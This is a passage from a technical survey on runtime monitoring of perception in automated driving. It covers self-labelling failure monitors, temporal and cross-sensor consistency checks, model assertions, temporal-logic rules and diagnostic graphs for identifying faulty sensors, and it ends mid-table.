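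Pooling experience from places that look alike reduces the number of visits needed. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the location-based method that pools experience in this way. The same change happened in "teach and repeat" navigation, where a person drives a robot along a route once and the robot then repeats it. An early method, described in the survey by Rahman and colleagues, needed several teaching runs to learn how well the robot would keep track of its position. Dequaire and colleagues instead predicted this from the appearance of the scene, which needed only one teaching run.

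Hawke and colleagues used repeated routes to correct the detector itself. Their system applied several scene filters to a pedestrian detector's output to find false detections. A filter might reject a pedestrian floating three metres above the road. The system then retrained the detector on the rejected images before the robot's next trip along the route. The survey reports that this needed no manual labels and was a workable alternative to hard-negative mining, the usual practice of collecting a detector's false detections and adding them to its training data. But the filters can only reject what the detector reports, so they supply no examples of missed objects.

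Hecker and colleagues predicted how hard a driving scene would be for a network that chooses a steering angle and speed from a front camera. They argued that such a network's failures cluster in heavy traffic, at complex junctions, and in bad weather or light. Their monitor learned to classify the current conditions as safe or hazardous for that network. Failure examples are easy to collect for this task because a recording of a human driver provides a reference steering angle and speed for every frame. The same recording doesn't provide reference answers for an object detector, because the driver's steering doesn't show where all the pedestrians were.

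### Robots that label their own failures

A robot can also label failures without an annotator if it has a second, more reliable source of the right answer. That source doesn't have to be available all the time. In a fleet, a few robots could carry an expensive lidar and collect training examples for the rest. The source could also be software that is too slow to run while driving but can process the recordings afterwards.

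Rabiee and Biswas first built such a monitor for obstacle avoidance, in a system called IVOA. The robot estimates distances with stereo cameras and also carries a Kinect, a camera that measures depth directly. The 2023 version makes its labels as follows:

1. The stereo software estimates the depth at each pixel of the left camera's image.
2. A program converts the Kinect's measurements into points in space and projects them into the same image, which gives the pixels a reference depth.
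3. The program subtracts the reference from the estimate. If the estimate is too large by more than a set limit, an obstacle is closer than the robot believes, and the label is a missed obstacle. If the estimate is too small by more than the limit, the label is a false obstacle. Anything in between is a success.
4. A convolutional network learns to predict the label from the patch of the left image around the pixel.

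After training, the monitor needs only the left image, so the robot can run without the Kinect. The researchers drove a small wheeled robot for more than 1.4 kilometres, indoors and outdoors, and recorded about 120,000 frames for training and testing. The monitor learned, for example, that reflections in puddles cause false obstacle detections.

Visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) software follows distinctive points, such as the corner of a window, from one image to the next and uses their movement to work out where the camera is and what the surroundings look like. When it matches a point to the wrong spot in a new image, its estimate of the camera's position becomes less accurate. Rabiee and Biswas's system, IV-SLAM, learns which parts of an image produce bad matches, using labels from a later consistency test.

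To make a label, the software uses all the images so far to estimate where the point lies in space and how the camera has moved. It then calculates where the point should appear in the current image. The distance between that position and the matched one is the reprojection error. These errors exist only at scattered points, so the software fills in the area between them with a statistical method called Gaussian process regression. It excludes regions where the interpolation is too uncertain from training. The network learns to predict the resulting error map from the image alone.

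At runtime, IV-SLAM reduces the influence of points in regions where it expects large errors, rather than raising an alarm. On real campus routes held back for testing, it averaged 621 metres between tracking failures, compared with 357 for ORB-SLAM, the system it was built on. Its average error in estimated movement was 5.9%, compared with 9.2% for ORB-SLAM. On KITTI, where ORB-SLAM never lost track, both systems had a movement error of 0.77%. On two simulated routes with fast turns, IV-SLAM lost track more often than ORB-SLAM because it had discarded unreliable points and couldn't find enough new ones to replace them.

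### When the supervising signal is wrong

Errors in the Kinect reference can produce wrong labels in two ways. If the Kinect is wrong and the stereo estimate is right, the program records a failure that didn't happen, and the monitor learns to raise false alarms in similar places. If both are wrong in the same way, the program records a success. For example, both might measure the distance to the wall behind a glass door instead of the distance to the door, and the monitor would then learn to treat glass doors as safe. Training on many examples partly averages out random errors in the reference, but not errors that recur at every glass door.

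The main danger in IV-SLAM is a wrong estimate of the camera's movement, which would put every calculated position in the wrong place and give good matches large errors. Rabiee and Biswas therefore use a statistical test to check that the estimate agrees with one from a lidar-based system. This check is sensible, but it weakens their point that consistency over time makes a high-quality sensor unnecessary. On the real routes, the same lidar software, with more computing time, also provided the reference for measuring movement error, so a lidar mistake could affect both the training labels and the evaluation. The distance between tracking failures is safer evidence, because losing track is visible without a reference.

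They did not train a monitor with a deliberately faulty reference, so it is unclear how many wrong labels the method tolerates. They also leave object detection to future work, which is a harder case than depth estimation because a lidar measures how far away something is but not whether it is a pedestrian.

### Simulated and corrupted images

A simulator provides the correct answers automatically. Rabiee and Biswas used AirSim, which gives the true depth of every pixel, and drove a virtual car for more than 60 kilometres in clear weather, on wet roads, and among snow and fallen leaves. But they tested the simulator-trained monitors in the simulator and the real robot's monitors on real recordings, so their results don't show whether a monitor trained on simulated failures would detect real ones.

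Another option is to corrupt real images, for example by adding artificial fog until the detector misses objects. The original labels still apply, so each image can supply many failures. However, the monitor may learn to recognise the fog instead of the failure. Suppose that half the images in a test have added fog, and that the detector fails on 60% of the foggy images and 10% of the clear ones. A monitor that only recognises fog would reach an AUROC of 0.77 on the whole set but do no better than chance on the clear images alone. A fair test would score the monitor only on uncorrupted images and compare it with one trained on natural failures.

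Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub used simulated fog to test their missed-sign monitor. The monitor probably got worse in fog by more than the drop in precision described earlier suggests. The detector missed more signs in fog, so the monitor had more real failures to find, which would have raised its precision if its quality had stayed the same.

### Moving a monitor to a new dataset

The 2026 studies of LFA and TRIM don't measure how much worse a monitor performs on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Keser and Knoll conclude from their BDD100K results that LFA "generalizes beyond KITTI", but they trained a new monitor for BDD100K, so the results show that the method works on both datasets, not that a trained monitor carries over from one to the other. Yatbaz and colleagues evaluate TRIM on a single dataset with a single detector and leave others to future work.

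A monitor's design may also need to change with the dataset or sensor. In *Run-time Introspection of 2D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) set the weakest activations in the detector's last backbone layer to zero before passing them to a classifier. Keser and Knoll, who used this method as a baseline, report that the best share to remove was 90% on KITTI and 75% on BDD100K. For lidar detectors, this step makes no difference, since Yatbaz and colleagues found in their 3D study that far fewer than 1% of the activations were above zero to begin with. In that study, earlier layers gave better error detection than the last one but required more computation.

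The 2D study also compares monitors under dataset shift, using three detectors on KITTI and BDD. In its main result, the new method's miss rate for failures on BDD was 9 to 17 percentage points lower than that of earlier methods. This figure compares different monitors, so it doesn't measure how much worse any one of them gets on unfamiliar data.

Two of the older experiments described earlier are more encouraging. The missed-sign monitor did as well on German images as on Belgian ones, and the sliding-window monitor of Rahman and colleagues scored well on datasets that neither it nor the detector had trained on. But the sliding-window study tested only on new datasets, so it has no score on familiar data for comparison.

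Rabiee and Biswas used simulation to compare a monitor's performance in familiar and new surroundings. They trained a stereo depth network and its monitor in a virtual city, then tested both on new routes in that city and in a residential neighbourhood absent from the training data. A pixel counted as a failure if its depth was wrong by more than a metre. The monitor's reported recall fell from 0.870 in the city to 0.816 in the neighbourhood.

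This figure must be the average of the recall for failures and the recall for successes, rather than monitor recall in the usual sense, because the paper also gives 0.50 for a method that flagged almost no pixels. That method's F1 scores then imply that 2.5% of the pixels were failures in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. These shares can be used to calculate approximate values for monitor recall and the false-alarm rate. The table includes two uncertainty-based methods, which Rabiee and Biswas also tuned on city data.

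| Method | City: recall | City: false-alarm rate | Neighbourhood: recall | Neighbourhood: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor trained on failures | 80% | 5% | 74% | 11% |
| Ensemble of three depth networks | 74% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% | 7% | 72% | 9% |

The trained monitor caught the most failures in both places, but its false-alarm rate doubled in the neighbourhood. The performance of the ensemble, which measures how much three separately trained networks disagree, dropped less there. Rabiee and Biswas also trained three monitors and averaged their predictions. By the same calculation, this brought recall in the neighbourhood back to about 79%, with false alarms on about 13% of correct pixels.

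## How do consistency checks find errors?

A consistency check looks for outputs that cannot all be right. If a detector reports a car in one frame and nothing in the same place a tenth of a second later, one of the two outputs is probably wrong, because a car would not disappear that quickly. A monitor can detect this conflict without ground truth.

Two outputs that agree can both be wrong in the same way, so agreement doesn't show that either is correct. A contradiction reliably indicates an error only if the assumption behind the check is reliable. The assumption that two solid cars can't occupy the same space always holds, but the assumption that a visible car will stay visible fails when the car drives behind a van. Most of the checks below rely on assumptions with exceptions like this, and each exception causes a false alarm.

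### A car that disappears for one frame

Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second, and the detector reports a car in frames 1, 2, 4 and 5 but not in frame 3. The centre of the car's box is at pixel column 400 in frame 1 and 412 in frame 2. A tracker, which is software that links detections of the same object over time, calculates that the car moves 12 pixels per frame and predicts a box centred at column 424 in frame 3. No detection in frame 3 overlaps the predicted box. In frame 4 the detector reports the car at column 436, where the same motion would put it, so the car was almost certainly present in frame 3 and the detector missed it.

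The monitor can raise the alarm in frame 3, as soon as the prediction has no match, or wait until the detector finds the car again. An immediate alarm leaves time to brake, but the monitor will also raise one whenever a car turns into a side street. Waiting avoids those false alarms, but the alarm then comes only after the gap has ended, or never if the detector doesn't find the car again.

Even with waiting, some false alarms remain, because a car that passes behind a van also reappears. Developers therefore set a time threshold, *T*, and count a gap as an error only if it is shorter than *T*. In an invented example, boxes disappear and return 100 times during a drive. The detector missed a visible car in 60 of these cases, and the car was out of sight in the other 40.

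| Threshold *T* | Misses caught (of 60) | False alarms (of 40) | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 30 | 2 | 94% |
| 1 second | 50 | 15 | 77% |
| 3 seconds | 58 | 34 | 63% |

A short threshold gives few false alarms, because cars rarely pass behind something in under 0.3 seconds. But it excludes the longest misses, which are the most dangerous. Developers can improve the trade-off by suppressing the alarm when the predicted position lies behind a nearer vehicle, if the detector has found that vehicle.

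### Missed cars in video and stereo images

In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) built a monitor for missed cars using two consistency checks. One compares detections over time, and the other compares them between two camera views. They left out false detections because detectors missed far more cars than they falsely detected, and because test drivers notice when a car brakes for no reason.

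In the check across time, a tracker predicts where each car should be in the current frame. If no detection has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a predicted box, that box becomes a candidate for a missed car. The stereo check uses disparity, the distance by which a point shifts sideways between the two images. It moves each box from the right image into the left one by the median disparity inside the box. A moved box without a matching detection also becomes a candidate.

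Many candidates are not missed cars, because the tracker can drift off its target, disparity is unreliable for small objects, and a false detection in one image also produces a box without a match. Ramanagopal and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to pick out the real misses, using features such as the candidate's size, its position and its overlap with other boxes. The full system thus learns from labelled failures, although the training images came from a video game, which supplies the labels automatically.

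They tested it on KITTI with three detectors that were also trained only on game images. The table gives the average precision for finding real misses among the candidates, first with every candidate treated as an error and then with the classifier.

| Detector and its own average precision | Time, all candidates | Time, with classifier | Stereo, all candidates | Stereo, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
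| SSD, 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN, 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC, 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

These scores don't measure monitor recall, because a missed car that never became a candidate doesn't count against them.

The most accurate detector, RRC, also had the most reliable candidates. A box without a match reveals a missed car only if the box is correct, and a better detector produces more correct boxes. This is encouraging because the monitors trained on the failures of human-pose software helped less as that software got more accurate. But three detectors are too few to establish a trend, and all are weak by current standards.

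The two checks mostly flagged different errors. With RRC on KITTI, the check across time flagged 1,335 cars as missed and the stereo check flagged 1,509, but only 493 were flagged by both. Some of the difference could come from false alarms. However, when the researchers added the flagged cars to the detectors' output, F1 rose from 84.0% to 87.5% for RRC, from 80.2% to 81.0% for Faster R-CNN and from 69.6% to 73.9% for SSD.

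The method needs no labels once it is trained, so Ramanagopal and colleagues could also run it on unlabelled drives through Oxford. At several intersections, it flagged about twice as many misses per frame as at others that looked similar. A test team could use this difference to decide where to drive more.

### Model assertions

Programmers have long used assertions, short tests inside a program that check a condition that should always hold. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, applied the idea to neural networks. A model assertion is a function that takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a number, which is zero if nothing looks wrong and higher for more serious problems. For a single car, a simplified assertion against flickering could look like this:

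```python
def flicker(frames_seen, max_gap):
    alarms = 0
    for earlier, later in zip(frames_seen, frames_seen[1:]):
        missing = later - earlier - 1
        if 0 < missing <= max_gap:
            alarms += 1
    return alarms
```

The function goes through the frames in which the detector reported the car and counts the short gaps between them. For frames 1, 2, 4 and 5, it returns 1. Other code has to establish that the boxes in frames 2 and 4 belong to the same car. Kang and colleagues wrote each of their assertions in fewer than 25 lines, or up to 60 with helper functions.

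Three assertions were tested on an object detector running on video of a street at night. One flagged objects that flicker in and out of detection, one flagged objects that appear only briefly, and one flagged three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily. On driving scenes from nuScenes, another check compared a camera detector with a lidar detector by projecting the lidar detector's boxes into the image. The flicker check was not used there, because two labelled frames per second are too few for short gaps to show up.

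The researchers then examined 50 random alarms from each assertion by hand. The model's output was wrong in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the brief-appearance alarms, 100% of the overlap alarms and 98% of the camera-lidar alarms. All the remaining flicker and brief-appearance alarms came from mistakes in linking boxes to the same object. With only 50 samples per assertion, even a perfect score is compatible with about 6% of alarms being false. These figures also do not measure the monitors' recall, because nobody counted the errors that set off no alarm.

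Some of the errors had higher confidence than 94% of all the detector's boxes. A monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed them.

An assertion can also suggest a correction. If the detector misses a car in frame 3 but finds it in frames 2 and 4, the average of those two boxes can serve as a label. Kang and colleagues retrained the street detector without human labels on 1,000 frames, 750 of which had set off the flicker assertion. Its mAP on video from another day rose from 34.4 to 49.9 (out of 100). For nuScenes, they used the lidar detector's boxes as labels for the camera detector, whose mAP rose from 10.6 to 14.1. Part of the street detector's larger gain may have come from training on footage from that street, since it had previously learned from still photographs.

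The assertions also helped choose frames for people to label. With a selection method based on them, the street detector reached a mAP of 62 with 40% fewer labels than with random or uncertainty-based selection.

### Comparing different sensors

Comparing sensors that work in different ways can expose errors that checks across time miss. A camera detector may mistake a picture of a truck for a real one in every frame, so its outputs stay consistent. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a test vehicle whose camera model classified a poster as a truck. The lidar model reported no vehicle there, and the monitor flagged the mismatch.

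The second sensor doesn't need its own detector. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes the position, size and heading that a model predicted for a vehicle and uses a physical simulation to calculate which radar reflections such a vehicle should produce. The monitor then compares these with the reflections the radar received, using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the points of one pattern would have to move to form the other. If the model predicts the wrong heading for a car, for example, the real reflections should come from different places than the simulated ones.

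Comparing sensors can also reveal a camera that has shifted out of alignment. Its bounding boxes still move smoothly from frame to frame but no longer line up with the lidar's. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recommends cross-sensor checks for such calibration faults. For software faults that cause missing or outdated frames, it suggests checking timestamps and frame order instead.

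Sensors also disagree because they are good at different things. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, found that 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. If lidar checks the camera, each of these cones could set off a false alarm, so developers may need a different rule for each kind of object. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a disagreement alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

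### Rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for describing the order and timing of events, with operators such as "always", "until" and "in the previous frame". A developer writes only a rule in this language, and a general-purpose program checks whether the perception model's outputs satisfy it. Such rules are also precise enough for a car manufacturer to specify what a supplier's perception system must do.

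Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, present a tool that checks these rules while the system is running. In simplified notation, one of their rules is:

∀*a*: (confidence(*a*) > 0.8 ∧ *a* is away from the image edge) ⇒ previous frame: ∃*b*: (*b* = *a* ∧ confidence(*b*) > 0.7)

In words, if the detector reports an object with a confidence above 0.8 and the object is not near the edge of the image, then it must also have reported the same object in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. In the earlier example, the rule raises an alarm in frame 4 because the detector reports the car there but not in frame 3. Objects near the edge are exempt because they may only just have come into view. A car that emerges from behind a van in the middle of the image still causes a false alarm.

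A rule written in formal notation can still be wrong. Another PerceMon rule is meant to ensure that an object's box overlaps its own box in the previous frame by at least 30%. But the printed formula only requires the previous frame to contain some object *b* for which "if *b* is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so any other object in the previous frame satisfies the formula. With two cars in view, a box could jump across the image without triggering an alarm. Replacing "if … then" with "and" would fix this. The error may be only a misprint.

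Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the rules in a driving simulator and measured how long the checks took. They did not measure how many errors the rules caught. Checking one frame took about 0.007 milliseconds with two objects and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a rule refers to at once, so rules about the relations between several objects can become slow to check.

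*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a logic that can also describe regions in space. One of its rules requires every three-dimensional box to contain at least one lidar point. Another requires the system to assign a class to a new object within a second and keep that class until the object disappears. In a short KITTI sequence, a detector broke the second rule by changing a cyclist into a pedestrian in the third frame. If that rule is too strict, developers can instead require the right class in four out of five frames.

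The class rule relates to the fatal Uber accident of 2018. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path. Their tool checks recordings after a drive, not live data. It also found inconsistencies in the human labels of public driving datasets.

### People and their body parts

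A person has a head, a torso and limbs, so if one detector finds an arm where another finds no person, this suggests that the second detector missed someone. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor based on this constraint. One model detects whole people, and another detects eight kinds of body part, such as heads, hands and feet. The monitor raises an alarm for a missed person if no person box covers enough of a body-part box, and for a false detection if a person box contains no body part.

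For comparison, the researchers replaced the body-part model with a second model that detects whole people, so the monitor simply compared two models that do the same task. They also trained a single model to detect both people and body parts, and checked its outputs against each other. They used 11,691 everyday photographs from COCO for the test. The monitor's recall and false-alarm rate per image for missed people, calculated from the researchers' counts, are shown below.

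| Detector type | Second person model | Separate body-part model | One model for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 10% recall, 0.7% false alarms | 44%, 6.3% | 52%, 4.5% |
| YOLOX | 20% recall, 1.3% false alarms | 40%, 2.7% | 45%, 3.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 3% recall, 0.3% false alarms | 42%, 5.6% | 52%, 6.2% |

The second person model caught few errors, probably because two models trained for the same task on the same images tend to miss the same people. A body-part model can still find a person's hand when most of their body is out of view. But the comparison is not entirely even, because the body-part model also raised more false alarms. With YOLOX, it doubled both the recall and the false-alarm rate, and the results don't show whether the second person model could have done the same with a lower confidence threshold.

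The person detectors had trained on only 13,483 images and missed at least one person in 27% to 34% of the test images. A stronger detector would miss fewer people, and those it missed might also be too small or hidden for the body-part model to detect.

The check was much worse at finding false detections, with a recall of 9% to 21% when it used a separate body-part model. This is probably because a badly placed box around a real person also counts as a false detection, but usually contains a head or an arm and so passes the check. Training one model for both tasks reduced the number of images with false detections by 36% to 46%, but the check then caught only 2% to 6% of the remaining ones.

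### Models that answer in language

A vision-language model takes an image and answers questions about it in text. A monitor can test such a model by asking the same question several times. If the model recognises three cars, it should report three each time, whereas objects that it makes up are more likely to vary from one answer to the next. Because two answers can agree even when their wording differs, another language model is often used to compare their meaning.

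*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 daytime street images from nuScenes. LLaVA, an open model, listed the traffic objects in each image five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model by 2026, then judged whether each of the other four answers supported the first. The monitor accepted the first answer if the average score was above 0.5.

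The monitor raised an alarm on 305 of the 310 wrong answers, a recall of 98%, but also on 633 of the 690 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 92%. Only 33% of its alarms were right, hardly more than the 31% expected from random alarms. A second run gave almost the same result. Small differences between lists could explain the false alarms, since an answer with six cars doesn't fully support one with seven.

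Even these figures are uncertain, because the paper also reports that only 7.8% of LLaVA's answers matched the human labels exactly. That would make 78 answers correct, not 690, so the two results must use different definitions of a correct answer. Under the strict definition, most of the alarms could be justified. But the monitor would still reject 94% of the answers, too many for a car to rely on the model. The monitor is also slow, because each response took about six seconds and it needs five answers and four judgements per image.

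Giving the judge better evidence can help, as results from a related check on driving models suggest. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a model's stated reasoning matches its planned path, so it looks for errors in planning more than in perception. In one case, the stated plan was a small move to the left, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. The two were consistent because the road curved right and the car moved left within it. A judge given only the path's coordinates often mistook such curves for sideways moves and raised false alarms. With positions relative to the lane, a small 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 with coordinates alone. Opus 5.5 reached 0.82 when it also had the lane positions.

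## What do consistency checks miss, and can they tell which output is wrong?

Consistency checks can't catch shared failures, the errors that both compared sources make, so they can catch fewer of a detector's errors when more of those errors are shared.

We can estimate this limit for cameras and lidar from detection counts by Cao and colleagues. They ran a camera-only detector, StreamPETR, and a lidar-only detector, TransFusion-L, on nuScenes scenes with 187,544 labelled objects. Of these objects, 37.8% were found by both detectors, 8.6% by only the camera detector, 22.4% by only the lidar detector, and 31.2% by neither.

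Suppose the camera detector is the base model and the monitor compares it with the lidar detector. The camera detector misses 53.6% of the objects, 22.4% that only lidar finds and 31.2% that neither finds. The comparison can expose a miss only if the lidar detector found the object, so it can catch at most 22.4/53.6, or about 42%, of the misses. The table repeats the calculation for bicycles and for two distances, and also with the camera checking the lidar. Its last column shows how many objects both detectors would miss if their misses were independent.

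| Objects | Camera misses | Share of these that lidar finds | Share of lidar's misses that the camera finds | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 42% | 22% | 31.2% | 21.3% |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 29% | 24% | 46.0% | 38.8% |
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 72% | 67% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 24% | 6% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The comparison works best close to the car, where an undetected object is most urgent. Beyond 50 metres, it detects only a quarter of the camera's misses, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs more than 50 metres to stop.

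Both detectors miss 31.2% of all objects, compared with the 21.3% expected if their misses were independent. Distance is one reason, because a far-off object covers few pixels and returns few laser points, but it seems to explain only part of the gap. The overall figures imply that about 8% of the objects lie within 10 metres, 42% at 10 to 30 metres, 29% at 30 to 50 metres and 21% beyond that. If the misses were independent within each of these bands, both detectors would miss about 24% of all objects, so differences between the bands account for roughly a quarter of the gap. Differences in distance within a band may explain some more of it. Occlusion is another likely cause, since a van that hides most of a cyclist hides her from both sensors.

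Cao and colleagues collected these figures to improve sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one set of detections. They didn't build a monitor, so the 42% is inferred from their counts, and it depends on which detectors they used and how they decided that an object had been found. With a weaker camera detector, for example, the share of pedestrians that only the camera found fell from 13.7% to 6.4%. They counted an object as found only if a detector reported it with a confidence of at least 0.3 and the predicted box, seen from above, had an IoU of more than 0.3 with the real one. That is strict for small objects. If a pedestrian's box is 0.7 metres square, an error of about 0.4 metres turns a detection into a miss, and camera detectors estimate distance poorly. Some of the objects that "neither" detector found may therefore be ones that the camera detector reported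 slightly out of place.

Comparing the two detectors is even less useful for finding missed objects if the car already combines them. If the car accepts every object that either detector reports, its output already includes the 22.4% that only lidar finds. The remaining misses are the 31.2% that neither detector reports, which the comparison can't expose.

### Why separate models fail together

Training two models separately, which developers often hope will prevent shared failures, may not make their errors independent. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested this on simple image classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters. They measured the correlation between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both networks fail on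 the same images. The correlation was close to 0.60 even for networks with different training data, architectures and starting weights.

If two networks each have an error rate *p* and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on a share *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of the images. With an error rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.6, that is 3.1% of the images, compared with 0.25% for independent errors. The second network would also be wrong on 62% of the images that the first gets wrong. Comparing the labels of two classifiers would still expose some of these shared errors, because the classifiers can give different wrong labels. If two detectors miss the same object, comparing their outputs won't reveal the error.

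The effect is larger when failures are rare. If two independent networks each fail once in 1,000 images, they fail together once in a million. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, they fail together about 600 times as often. An engineer who assumed independence would greatly overestimate the pair's safety.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried two ways to reduce the correlation between the networks' errors. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digits, as a simple stand-in for different sensors, lowered the correlation but didn't remove it. Training with a penalty on shared errors brought the average correlation to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate. By the same measure, the misses of Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors have a correlation of about 0.40. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but using different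 real sensors evidently doesn't make errors independent either.

Some conditions disrupt two sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that driving systems coped fairly well when one sensor lost part of its data, because the other sensor made up for it. But strong light overexposed the camera and saturated the lidar at the same time, and safety violations became significantly more frequent.

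### Which output is wrong?

Even when a comparison exposes an error, it doesn't show which of the two outputs is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) distinguishes fault detection, noticing that something is wrong, from fault identification, working out what it is. Detection may be enough for a car to slow down as a precaution, but the car needs identification to decide which sensor to keep relying on, and engineers need it to know which part to repair.

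Knowledge about the sensors can help tell which output is wrong. In Cao and colleagues' data, some traffic cones and pedestrians returned fewer than five laser points, and only the camera detector succeeded in 54% to 67% of these cases. This is a reason to take a cone seriously when only the camera detects it. But every object in their data was real, and they didn't count false detections, so the figures don't show how likely such a detection is to be correct.

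*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that sensor fusion can hide a fault without identifying the faulty sensor. It also describes a method by Jin and colleagues that identifies camera and lidar faults by treating radar as a fault-free reference. This works as long as the radar is right, but radar has faults too, such as reflections that look like extra vehicles.

### Diagnostic graphs

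Antonante and colleagues combine the results of many tests to identify what has failed. They describe a perception system as a set of modules, such as a camera detector, and their outputs. Each module and each output has one or more failure modes, which are the specific ways it can go wrong. A diagnostic test checks some of these failure modes and either passes or fails. The diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes it checks. It can also include known relations, such as the fact that a module must be faulty if its output is.

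The simplest way to use the graph is to search for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results. In an example with camera, lidar and radar detectors, each detector is either right or wrong, and the tests compare every pair. The table shows the results in five situations.

| Wrong detectors | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
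| Camera | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Lidar | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Camera and lidar, with the same error | Pass | Fail | Fail |

If only the camera is wrong, both tests that involve it fail and the lidar–radar test passes. A single fault can explain this pattern only if it is in the camera. But the last two rows are identical. If the camera and lidar detectors miss the same deer and only the radar detects it, the explanation with the fewest faults is that the radar is wrong, so the search identifies the only correct detector as the faulty one. If all three tests fail, at least two detectors must be wrong, but the results don't show which ones.

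### How many faults a system can identify

Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify every fault correctly, provided that no more than κ failure modes are active at once. Whether this holds depends on how reliable the tests are. The paper defines three versions:

- An OR test fails whenever at least one of the failure modes it checks is active, and otherwise passes.
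- A Weak-OR test behaves in the same way unless all the failure modes it checks are active, in which case it can pass or fail. This allows for shared failures.
- A Weaker-OR test always passes when nothing is wrong, but can pass or fail if there is any fault.

(The printed formula for the Weak-OR test has "pass" and "fail" the wrong way round, but the explanation below it is clear.)

For Weak-OR tests that each check exactly two failure modes, the paper gives conditions that guarantee diagnosability, based on earlier work on computers with several processors. A system with *N* failure modes is κ-diagnosable if:

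1. κ is at most (*N* − 1)/2, so the faults are always a minority;
2. at least κ tests check each failure mode;
3. for every whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1, and every group of *N* − 2κ + *q* failure modes, more than *q* failure modes outside the group share a test with one inside it.

In the example, *N* is 3, so the first condition limits κ to 1. The second holds for κ = 1 because two tests check each detector. The third holds because *q* can only be 0 and each group contains a single detector, which shares tests with the two others. The system can therefore identify any single fault. With only two detectors, (*N* − 1)/2 is one half, so κ must be 0, and comparing the detectors cannot show which one is wrong.

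Weaker-OR tests give no such guarantee, no matter how many detectors there are. A faulty camera could pass every test and so look the same as one without a fault.

The paper's other main method looks for the most probable set of faults instead of the smallest, using a factor graph, a model that multiplies the probabilities of the individual test results and faults. It learns from labelled examples how often each fault occurs, how often each test detects it, and how often the test fails when there is no fault. Suppose the camera is wrong 10% of the time and the lidar 2%, independently, and a test between them is equally likely to detect either fault. When that test fails, a fault in the camera alone is about five times as likely as one in the lidar alone. The smallest-set search would treat the two explanations as equally good.

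### Tests with Baidu Apollo

Antonante and colleagues tried these methods on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a driving simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the fusion module that combines their outputs. Each module's output could fail in three ways: a missed object or false detection (a single category in the paper), an object more than 2.5 metres out of place, or an object with the wrong class. Each module also had one further failure mode, making 16 in total. For each of the six pairs of outputs, three tests compared the number, positions and classes of the objects in the area that both sensors covered, making 18 tests in total.

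Comparing only the number of objects is a weak test for missed objects. If the camera misses a pedestrian and the lidar misses a cyclist, both report the same number and the test passes. The position test would probably raise an alarm, because it would pair two objects that are far apart, but it would indicate the wrong kind of fault. The researchers also used these three tests to create the correct labels, by comparing each output with the simulator's true objects. An output with one missed object and one false detection could therefore be labelled as having neither.

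The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road. They covered different times of day, as well as rain and fog. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 samples, including 165 for the final evaluation. The training and evaluation samples seem to come from the same scenarios, so the results may be better than they would be on unfamiliar roads.

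The researchers compared the two methods with two simple rules and with four graph neural networks that learn directly from examples to identify active failure modes. When a test fails, one rule reports all the failure modes that the test checks. The other reports only those of the less reliable module, based on a fixed ranking (radar, fusion, lidar, camera). The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent and average runtime.

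| Method | Identifying output faults | Identifying module faults | Identifying all faults | Detecting any fault | Runtime |
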